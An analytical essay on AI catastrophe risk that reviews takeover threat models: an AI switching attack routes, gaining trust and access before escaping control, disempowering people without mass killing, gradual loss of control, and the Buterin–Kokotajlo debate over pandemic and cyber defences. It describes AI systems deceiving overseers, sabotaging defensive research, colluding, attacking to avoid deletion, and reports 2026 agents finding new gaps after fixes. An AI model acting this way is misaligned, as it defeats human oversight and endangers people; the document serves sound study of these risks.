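RAND examined three routes and asked whether an AI could use any of them to kill everyone. People who regard misaligned AI as a separate danger think this leaves out much of what would make it dangerous. An AI could switch between routes, and it could take control of the world while most people were still alive. Their case rests on four premises:

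- A1: a capable agent searches for the weakest point and changes routes when defenders close one, as a virus or an earthquake does not.
- A2: it can create vulnerabilities, for example by gaining people's trust and access to their systems.
- A3: it can win control without killing most people.
- A4: control can also pass to AI gradually, through delegation, with no pandemic or war.

The fragility view depends on its premises in combination, but these four are largely independent. A1 and A2 are reasons to doubt that repairs to known weaknesses would hold. A3 and A4 describe outcomes that better vaccines and fewer warheads would do little to prevent.

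### Changing routes

Substitution between routes means that an attacker switches to another route when defenders close one. The best measurements of it come from research on terrorism. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993) examined quarterly data on several kinds of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They found that hijackings and diplomatic incidents fell after the detectors were installed, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the total number of incidents did not change.

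The replacement can also be worse. An article from the US National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that attackers who switched from facilities to people may have caused fewer incidents but more harm to people.

These findings support A1, with some limits. Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack rise and fall together, so closing one route can reduce the use of another. Terrorists who give up hijacking can turn to kidnapping, which takes similar skills and equipment. But an AI that could no longer get pathogens would need another way to do harm on the same scale, and there may not be many.

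A defender should also spend money differently when an adversary chooses where to attack than when chance determines the damage. *Nature plays with dice* compares the best defence in each case. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it achieves most against chance, but spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites against an adversary.

Suppose a government has 30 units of money and faces two possible disasters, each of which would kill 100 people. Saving a life costs one unit in the first disaster and two in the second. If each disaster is equally likely, the government should spend everything on the first, which lowers the expected loss from 100 deaths to 85. But an attacker who can see this will cause the second disaster and kill 100. Against the attacker, the government should spend 10 units on the first disaster and 20 on the second, which limits the loss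 to 90 deaths either way.

Emergency planners often favour an "all-hazards" approach, which uses protections that work against every type of emergency. Zhuang and Bier (2007) point out that this approach does not explicitly consider how a terrorist would respond. A government that repaired only the weaknesses behind past epidemics and accidents might likewise leave others that a deliberate attacker could easily exploit.

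The evidence for A1 comes from terrorists, so A1 applies to human attackers as much as to AI. An AI would be a different kind of opponent only if it could find and try more routes than humans can, or do so faster. The agents at OpenAI did this on a small scale in July 2026, when they found a new gap within days after the company closed an earlier one.

Defences can also discourage an attack altogether. In an essay on when to worry about AI systems seeking power, Carlsmith treats the decision to "go rogue" as a choice between the AI's best rogue option and its best alternative. The choice depends on the chance of success, how bad failure would be for the AI, any inhibitions it has about the necessary steps, and how good the alternative is. In Carlsmith's example, an employee considers stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. If security improves, she might look for another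 way to steal, or she might decide that stealing isn't worth the risk. A1 is therefore strongest for an AI that has little to lose by trying.

### Creating the weakness it exploits

An AI might also create the vulnerability it later uses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) examines this possibility. It describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI already has, or could get, the access it needs to escape control, and only a "catalyst" is missing.

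The catalyst can be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which a system fails for some other reason. As an example, Stix and colleagues describe how a rare string of characters caused errors in two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. When a user asked what the string referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". They consider a catalyst necessary but not sufficient, since a misaligned system with no useful access could not escape control.

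Society could enter this state in two ways. In a human-led increase in vulnerability, people give an AI wide access because they misjudge it, accept more risk for better performance, or fear falling behind competitors. In an AI-led increase, the AI gets around its limits, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw. An AI can also use limited access to gain more; for instance, one that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials may be able to give itself more computing power or higher privileges.

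Whether people gave a misaligned AI control of a power grid or the AI took it affects the line between the two causes. Suppose developers had built a well-behaved AI instead. If people had still given it control of the grid, a malfunction could still cause a disaster. But a well-behaved AI would not have taken control for itself, so in the second case the vulnerability would never have arisen. There, the misaligned AI and the vulnerability are not separate causes, because the AI created the vulnerability. Blaming the fragile world would then mean blaming people for failing to stop the AI from weakening it.

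Real cases may be hard to classify. A hospital might give an AI more access after five years of faultless work. If the AI behaved well only to gain trust, the increase in access was AI-led, but the hospital's records might look the same either way. An AI could also persuade a poorly informed manager to grant it a permission, in which case both the manager and the AI contributed.

A2 is weaker as an argument about misaligned AI in particular because a well-aligned system with too much access could also cause a catastrophe if it malfunctioned. Limiting what AI systems can access protects against both malfunction and misalignment, whereas better alignment protects only against misalignment.

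Stix and colleagues think that a society in this state would probably lose control eventually, since nobody can guarantee that a catalyst will never occur. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice". If the chance of disaster stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 37 per cent, and it would keep falling after that. But if the annual chance started at 1 per cent and better safeguards halved it every year, the total risk over all future years would stay below 2 per cent. Their conclusion depends on how quickly safeguards improve, and they do not estimate any probabilities. They also accept that strong limits and monitoring could, in theory, prevent a loss of control indefinitely.

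### Control without mass killing

RAND's team counted survivors because it was studying extinction, but disempowerment requires much less. *AI could defeat all of us combined* defines defeat as a situation in which everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so people would survive in two of the three outcomes.

The Existential Risk Observatory centres its reply to RAND on A3. It argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects, citing the Netherlands in 1940. The country surrendered after German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of its population of 9 million. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people, far fewer than would die in any of RAND's extinction scenarios.

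The example shows that a population can give up long before most of it is dead, but the percentage is misleading because it counts only deaths from the bombing. Before the bombing, German troops had been fighting in the country for four days and had killed more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers. An AI would also need some force that people could not resist, or a convincing threat of one.

Britain fought on after heavier losses than the Dutch suffered in Rotterdam. German bombing in 1940 and 1941 killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, about seven times as large a share of the population, but Britain still had a navy, an air force and a sea between itself and the German army. The Observatory acknowledges that the Dutch might have fought harder, but writes that they considered further resistance meaningless. People's belief that they can still resist appears to matter more than the number of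 deaths.

The occupation of the Netherlands also ended after five years, because other countries defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, no outside army could remove it, which makes A3 more worrying than the Dutch example suggests. But the German occupiers relied on Dutch officials and railway workers, and an AI without capable robots would also rely on people, who could go on strike or sabotage its equipment.

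An AI that left people alive could force or pay them to keep the power stations running. This would remove one of the main obstacles RAND identifies, the need to operate without human maintainers. AI's dependence on people therefore protects humanity much less against disempowerment than against extinction.

The Observatory adds that an AI might weaken resistance by manipulating what people read and believe. It also thinks that an AI's capabilities matter more than its alignment, because a human with bad intentions could use the same system to take power. On this view, A3 supports both limiting how powerful AI systems become and making them safe.

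### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people direct them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent.

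If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and strikes would have little effect. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens. Voters might try to protect their position through politics, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. A firm that kept people in charge of important decisions could lose business to faster competitors.

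Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In relative disempowerment, people may remain wealthy but have little say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs. Neither requires AI systems to plan a takeover together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) traces the process to many local decisions to delegate that add up, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies it as unintentional, with no single defining event.

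A4 therefore supports only part of the conclusion. It is a reason to think that AI could be dangerous without a pandemic or a war, but the AI need not be misaligned, since every system could do exactly what its owner wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats such "systemic" risks separately from misalignment because no individual AI has to behave badly. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

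The fragility view does not fit this case well either. Society is vulnerable, because institutions may stop serving people they no longer need, but medical stockpiles and secure software would not fix this. Governments would have to protect people's income and political influence directly.

Armed forces face similar competitive pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders may come to think it irresponsible not to replace human operators with faster and cheaper AI. As operations became more complex, people would find it harder to oversee them. The paper suggests each country might benefit from insisting that its *adversaries* keep humans in control. In the false-warning case, for example, a country would be safer if an officer on the other side could doubt an alarm and refuse to act on it, as Petrov did.

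Direct evidence for gradual disempowerment is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead to actions that did not reflect the user's values. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some other conversations, users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and seemed to send them with little or no change.

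In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. This suggests that some people hand over personal decisions willingly, which would make gradual disempowerment harder to stop. But the study measured possible effects on individuals, who can rely on AI in personal matters without losing the right to vote. It provides little evidence about whether humanity as a whole is losing influence, or could not regain it.

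Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but not the resistance that would slow it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of advanced AI could cause political conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because economic pressure would affect the governments and media they would use to resist.

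Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but conflict does not necessarily lead to better control. A movement against automation could win legal protection for human decision-makers, but a government that feared unrest might rely more on AI for policing and so need its citizens' cooperation even less.

### Intelligence, resources and helpers

Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that a very intelligent AI would still need time, equipment and cooperation. The paper reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a fictional AI called Sable evades its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus replies that every obstacle Sable overcomes is also an opportunity to stop it. Developers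 could investigate warning signs, AI companies could protect their models better, and laboratories could tighten their security.

Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, when its training ends. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and nothing like the rest of the story has happened. This fits Kraus's view that intelligence is not the same as power, although only a few weeks have passed. Kraus also considers it unrealistic that Sable's makers do no real safety testing. The incidents of 2026 are less reassuring, since OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after its monitoring raised an alert.

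Kraus suggests that other AI systems might oppose one that tried to take over. Carlsmith agrees that a takeover by many systems needs extra explanation, because they would all have to be misaligned and either cooperate or go rogue at about the same time. But copies of one model are likely to share faults. At OpenAI, where most of the agents ran on one model, investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. Other AI systems are a more credible check if they differ from the one they are watching.

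### "It would find another way"

Supporters of A1 can answer any defence by saying that a sufficiently intelligent AI would get around it. Unless they specify how, or say what evidence would change their minds, no one can test the claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of a similar fault. The three critics run an AI company, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their complaint also concerns predictions about what AI systems will want, rather than how those systems will change routes. It is still reasonable to expect both kinds of prediction to be testable.

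Researchers could test a narrower version of A1 by giving AI agents a task in a simulated network, closing the routes the agents use most, and counting how often they find others. If newer models found other routes more often, that would support A1. Anthropic's re-runs of its Mythos 5 incident come close to such a test, since the model sometimes looked for another route after a clearer prompt made it abandon its original one. But the re-runs cover one model and one incident, so they cannot show what a far more capable system would do.

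It also matters whether different routes share a step. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one route, but that judging the overall risk requires examining alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. If several routes required the same money, human helpers or laboratory access, restricting those resources could block them all.

### How the argument changes with capability

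Barnett and colleagues compare AI at intermediate stages to Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but could not take over the world. A system at that level might have only three workable routes to a catastrophe, so closing two of them would make a large difference. Closing the same two would achieve little if a more advanced system had thirty.

Carlsmith distinguishes two properties of power-seeking that tend to increase with an AI's capability. Power-seeking is "easy" if an attempt is very likely to succeed, and "many-path" if many different methods are available. If power-seeking were easy, an AI could largely ignore the consequences of failure. Having many paths would let it seek power without taking any particular action it had been trained to avoid. An AI with neither advantage would have to consider whether an attempt was worth the risk, so moderate defences and imperfect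 training could together be enough to stop it.

| Premise | AI near human level | AI far beyond human level |
|---|---|---|
| A1: changing routes | Weak to moderate, since closing a few routes may leave none that works | Strong, since defenders may not know most of the routes |
| A2: creating vulnerabilities | Moderate, mostly through access that people grant | Strong, since the AI could obtain access without people noticing |
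| A3: control without mass killing | Weak for a single system, which would need many helpers | Strong, if people saw no prospect of resisting |
| A4: gradual loss of control | Already possible if AI is cheap and widely used | Stronger, since people could not check most decisions |

The ratings are judgements, and they assume that society's defences stay the same, although in practice defenders would also have better AI. Carlsmith doubts that the first superintelligent system would necessarily be able to take over alone, because somewhat weaker systems would already be helping people guard against it. But people would then depend on those weaker systems not to seek power themselves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how far such help could offset an attacker's advantage.

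## Whether defences can hold against a more capable AI

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and what it might do. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it finds that people are in its way, kills almost all of them with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed, and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

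In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts most of this story for the sake of argument but disputes the last step. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI "godlike economic and destructive powers" while leaving everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, even though it also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Kokotajlo (2025) replied point by point on LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Both think defenders would do better if superhuman AI took longer to arrive.

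### The takeover threshold

Buterin describes the AI's ability to eliminate humanity easily as "a knob" that people can turn. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, from the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, calls the setting of that knob the takeover threshold, meaning the level of capability at which an AI could disempower humanity. The threshold depends on the world as well as on the AI, since a system that could take over a badly defended world might fail in a well-defended one.

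Founders Pledge suggests raising the threshold by preparing ways to shut down dangerous systems quickly, training key officials to resist bribery and blackmail, and repairing weaknesses that a pandemic or nuclear crisis would expose. It also suggests keeping advanced AI out of nuclear weapons control and perhaps guaranteeing misaligned systems some resources so that they have less reason to seize everything.

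How much time better defences add depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a single scale could measure capability, and the best AI is 30 points below the threshold for overcoming existing defences and gains 10 points a year. It will reach the threshold in three years. A one-off 10-point improvement in defences delays that by a year. If defences improve by 5 points every year, the gap closes by 5 points a year and lasts six years. If they improve by 10 points a year, the AI never catches up.

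AI capability has no single scale, since an AI might be brilliant at hacking but unable to run a factory. An attacker can switch routes, so the threshold for defeating the defences is the capability that the easiest route requires. That threshold falls when people give AI systems wider access, or when robots make those systems less dependent on human workers.

Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack by a superintelligence if it prepared carefully. He doubts that such a rival would exist.

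### The pandemic arithmetic

Buterin's most specific claim is about R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 3, one case leads to 3 new ones, then 9, then 27. Defences that push the average below 1 make each round of infections smaller than the last, so the outbreak dies out.

As a rough illustration, Buterin suggests that filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, could cut it by a factor of 3. Even a simple boost to the immune defences of the airways might contribute a factor of 1.5. Together these give

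4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Epidemiologists usually put the R0 of measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, at 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.67 and 1.0, so the measures would end a measles outbreak at the lower end of the range and only just stop it from growing at the upper end. Buterin's own range for the combined reduction is a factor of 10 to 20, "if not more", and at a factor of 10 measles would still spread.

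Multiplying the factors can overstate the combined effect, because it assumes that each measure removes the same share of whatever transmission the others leave. Suppose one person with measles would infect 15 people in public buildings and 3 at home. Clean air in public buildings might reduce the 15 to 1.5, which cuts the total from 18 to 4.5, a factor of 4. Isolation after a fast test might reduce the 15 to 3, which cuts the total to 6, a factor of 3. Both measures act on the infections in public buildings, so together they leave 0.3 there and still 3 at home. Adding the immune boost brings the total down to 2.2, and the disease keeps spreading. The combined factor is about 8, whereas multiplying the separate factors gives 18. Filters in homes would help, so the result depends heavily on where people install them.

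The calculation also assumes that everyone adopts the measures. If the measures covered only the settings where 90 per cent of transmission happens, 15 per cent of the original transmission would remain. For a disease with an R0 of 12, coverage would have to reach 97 per cent to bring the average number of people each case infects below 1.

| Defences | R0 of 3 | R0 of 12 | R0 of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
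| Factor of 18, everywhere | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Factor of 10, everywhere | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Overlapping measures, factor of about 8 | 0.37 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Factor of 18, covering 90% of transmission | 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Defences much weaker than Buterin hopes for would therefore stop a moderately contagious disease, but they might not stop one that an attacker chose because it spreads easily or spreads by a route that clean air does not affect.

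Keeping R, the average number of further cases each case leads to, below 1 also limits an outbreak without preventing it. One initial infection then produces 1/(1 − R) cases in total on average, which is about 3 when R is 0.67 and 20 when R is 0.95. An attacker who could infect many people directly would still do great harm, but the harm would grow with the size of the attack and would not spread by itself to the whole world.

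Buterin's other defence is to continuously sequence the genetic material of viruses in the environment, so that an unfamiliar one sets off an alarm. This matters in the scenario because Consensus-1's plan depends on nobody noticing the infection until it has reached almost everyone.

### Three conditions and a deterrent

Buterin names three preconditions for these defences to work:

- local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all;
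- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's defences and disable them at once;
- Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. He expects developers to use AI eventually to find every serious flaw in a program before they release it. Some flaws would remain because people find it hard to specify what they want or wouldn't bother to perfect unimportant software, but he thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He bases this partly on a falling trend in bug rates, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool and extended into the future, and this is thin evidence for a claim about near-perfect software.

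He wants each person to have a loyal AI on their own device to protect them against manipulation. A superhuman persuader would then face a person whose adviser is almost as capable as it is. If this is too much to build in a few years, he thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and other key decision-makers.

The false-warning case depends on these last two conditions. A missile warning system is the kind of critical software that Buterin hopes to make free of serious flaws. Removing those flaws would stop an AI from inserting false data, but the AI could still convince leaders by other means that an enemy was about to strike.

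Kokotajlo replies that a country could survive a cyberattack and still lose. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat the robots and drones that Consensus-1 had built with the combined industry of the United States and China. He concedes that real events would probably be messier than the quick extermination in *AI 2027*.

Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, so his argument doesn't require a complete human victory. Carlsmith's account of AIs going rogue supports this if the AI has a lot to lose. Suppose it values complete control at 100, its present position at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. But if it expects its developers to delete it next month, its present position is worth almost nothing, and it might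 attack with only a 5 per cent chance of success.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect AIs to attack even when they are unlikely to succeed. An AI might fear deletion, misjudge its chances, or want less than control of the whole world. Anthropic found that its models had pursued tasks recklessly in the incidents of 2026, which makes misjudgement plausible. An attack that fails to achieve the AI's goal may still be a disaster. In the pathogen case, billions of people die but humanity survives, which Consensus-1 would count as a partial failure.

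### Protecting targets or pursuing attackers

Buterin wants defence to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. The second is the approach Bostrom describes, in which a dominant power watches everyone for signs of a coming attack. Buterin thinks rival states would not accept such a power, and that a capable AI could take over a centralised surveillance system and use it for its own attack. Defences such as air filters in a million buildings have no central control that an AI could seize.

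Kokotajlo says this is the one policy recommendation in the essay he may disagree with. He would also prefer to protect the sheep where possible, but notes that society deals with murder by pursuing murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AI systems at any time must be aligned, even if weaker ones are not.

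Kokotajlo's comparison with murder only partly supports his view. Pursuing murderers works because the police are much stronger than any murderer, but nobody could pursue a misaligned AI that was stronger than every government. The comparison is therefore a better argument for acting before such an AI exists than for relying on police afterwards. It also doesn't weaken the case for protecting people against less powerful attackers, including humans.

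### Who would build the defences

Buterin expects defenders to have AI only slightly behind the attacker's. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could surely install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. Kokotajlo thinks power would be too concentrated for defenders to keep up this way. In his 2028 scenario, the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors. New medical technologies still appear, but misaligned AI systems develop nearly all of them. He thinks even a rival six months behind might lose, and making its AI trustworthy would probably set it back by more than three months.

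Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, argues that if all the best AI systems were allied with each other and one defensive technology would block their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. He doubts that having hundreds of AI companies would solve this, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

Tom Davidson disagrees on both speed and sabotage. He argues that building large-scale physical infrastructure would take years, as would an AI takeover, so a six-month delay should not matter much. He is therefore more hopeful about a world in which only one company learns to make its AI safe, and sees this as a reason not to merge all AI development into a single project.

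Slow construction can also favour the attacker. It would delay an AI that needed millions of robots to win a war. But in the pathogen case, it would hurt the defender more, because the attacker needs only one release while the defender has to clean the air in most of the world's buildings.

Davidson suggests that a company could test for sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. If the experts found a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo answers that the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop its takeover, and that people would disagree about whether this was suspicious. As a comparison, he says that many people dislike the idea of a company with enormous unaccountable power,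 but do not treat OpenAI's failure to reform its own governance as proof of bad intent.

Lukas Finnveden replied that if everyone at the company insisted on building defences, the pressure would matter. Kokotajlo accepted this but expects the leaders to trust their AI and only a few junior employees to worry. The alert that OpenAI's staff set aside before the Hugging Face break-in slightly supports Kokotajlo's view. Davidson himself thinks companies are unlikely to make the effort his test requires.

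Finnveden and Davidson also disagree about whether several misaligned systems would join forces. Finnveden thinks the systems would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replies that people could offer any one of them a reward for informing on the others, backed by courts and contracts, whereas AI systems plotting to break the law would have little reason to trust each other's promises. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough, or could tell which AI was telling the truth. Nobody has evidence about how superhuman systems would bargain with each other, but Davidson's argument is at least a reason not to assume that they would act together.

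A well-behaved AI might also fail to stop an equally capable dangerous one. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued this in an October 2022 LessWrong post, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level ability across most tasks.) Destroying something is often easier than protecting it. Careful owners would also keep their AI within the law and might not trust it enough to let it act without permission, while an AI outside human control would have no such limits. An effective defence might require drastic steps, such as interfering with other people's computers, that these owners would never approve.

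Law-abiding defenders have the handicap Byrnes describes, but they also have advantages. They can use public money, call on the police and work in the open, while an escaped AI has to hide. His argument applies least to measures such as clean air and secure software, which defenders can adopt without breaking the law or even identifying the attacker.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, objected on the same page that people seldom build defences in advance. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Buterin admits that some of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timetable. He would reply that a world able to build everything else in *AI 2027* could build these too. That argument shows that the countermeasures would be possible, but not that anyone would pay for them.

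### When better technology favours the defender

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with defending, at a given level of technology. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies and notes that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe applied it to computer security in 2019. They found that when both sides invest more, the extra investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

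Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have probability *p* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders don't, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). As more capable AI raises *p* for both sides, this number rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls towards zero. But if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before an attack, the number keeps rising.

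| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Buterin's optimism about software corresponds to the bottom of the middle column. To reach that point, defenders must get through a dangerous period and then repair flaws about as fast as they find them.

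Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they accept that people might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but think that AI able to attack those systems will probably arrive before AI has secured them. They also expect superintelligence to create at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against, perhaps in biology or psychological manipulation. This second claim is harder to assess because it concerns technologies that nobody can yet describe.

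*Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) describes a similar transition. DeSouza, an executive at Google Cloud, writes that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but that the change creates "a critical window of risk". He has a commercial reason to stress the risk because he sells security products, but his forecast of a safer end state is close to Buterin's.

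Before 2026, most of the evidence came from contests. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes one run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61 per cent. The report also gives a reason to doubt that attackers always have the advantage. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, but usually has to complete several steps, and defenders can detect the attack at each one.

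In another contest, AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between success in attack and in defence when the defenders had to keep their systems running. This is evidence against a large advantage for attackers in that setting, but it does not show that the two sides were equal.

### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

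During 2026, AI tools began to find flaws in real software on a large scale. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws (*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to an article on that research in The Record (Greig, *Google*, 2026). By mid-November, the year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026).

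Repairs are harder to count. The best-known effort is Project Glasswing. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used it to give selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. VulnCheck, a security company that has criticised the project, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public record had reached 37,966 findings by 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the preceding eight weeks.

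These figures exaggerate the gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the larger number counts candidates that the model generated. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, and Anthropic had marked 5,087 as disclosed. The 217 fixes are about 4 per cent of those disclosures, compared with 0.6 per cent of all candidates. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, adds that the record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as Anthropic had marked as fixed, and notes that the company updates its record only occasionally.

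Even with these corrections, repair appears to be the slower step, at least in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work. Someone has to check each report, and many turn out to be minor. VulnCheck writes that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, rated six as low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine.

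So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI has found. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers had used about 1 per cent of them, and quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. Of the 442 flaws traced to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of two that attackers had used by November.

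A small share of a fast-growing total can still mean more attacks. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. They attribute the increase mainly to attacks on flaws that already had a fix. Attackers may find it easier to have AI work out what a fix changed, by comparing the old and new versions of a program, than to search for unknown flaws.

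The discovery of a flaw can therefore help both sides. A security firm's AI agent found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Within four days of the public announcement, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw, and five more groups followed within a week. Defenders had found it first, but customers who had not yet installed the fix were in more danger than before.

Defenders have also had successes. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that criminals planned to attack many targets through a previously unknown flaw, and that Google stopped them before they could begin. Google believes they used AI to develop the exploit.

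This record supports Buterin in part. AI that finds flaws quickly has not led to a collapse of computer security, and defenders are using it on a large scale. The record gives less support to his expectation that developers will remove all the important flaws. Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to a very capable model, which is a better position than the one he imagines, and repairs still lagged behind. The attackers in these figures were also mostly people with ordinary criminal or political aims, who had no reason to save up flaws for an attack on every system at once. Buterin's second precondition requires defenders to withstand that kind of attack.

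### From software to biology

We should expect physical defences against a pandemic to spread more slowly than software repairs. Once a developer has written a repair, copying it costs almost nothing, yet organisations can still take weeks to install it. Vaccines also need factories, and filters need someone to fit them in each building. Software companies can rewrite a faulty program, but nobody can redesign the human body to remove the weaknesses that pathogens use.

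Defenders of software also get far more practice than defenders against biological attacks, because they face attacks every day and survive most of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A low rate of exploited software flaws is therefore weak evidence of how often attacks with a pathogen would succeed.

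Biological attacks are in some ways easier to defend against than cyberattacks. A hacker can test an attack thousands of times in an afternoon and run it from another continent, but making a pathogen takes physical work that the authorities might notice.

An air filter also removes many kinds of airborne pathogen, including ones that nobody has identified, whereas a software repair removes one known flaw and can show attackers where to look. Defenders would not have to find each pathogen before attackers did, but they would have to pay for equipment in places where no outbreak had yet occurred and keep it working.

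## A worked calculation of how prevention and resilience combine

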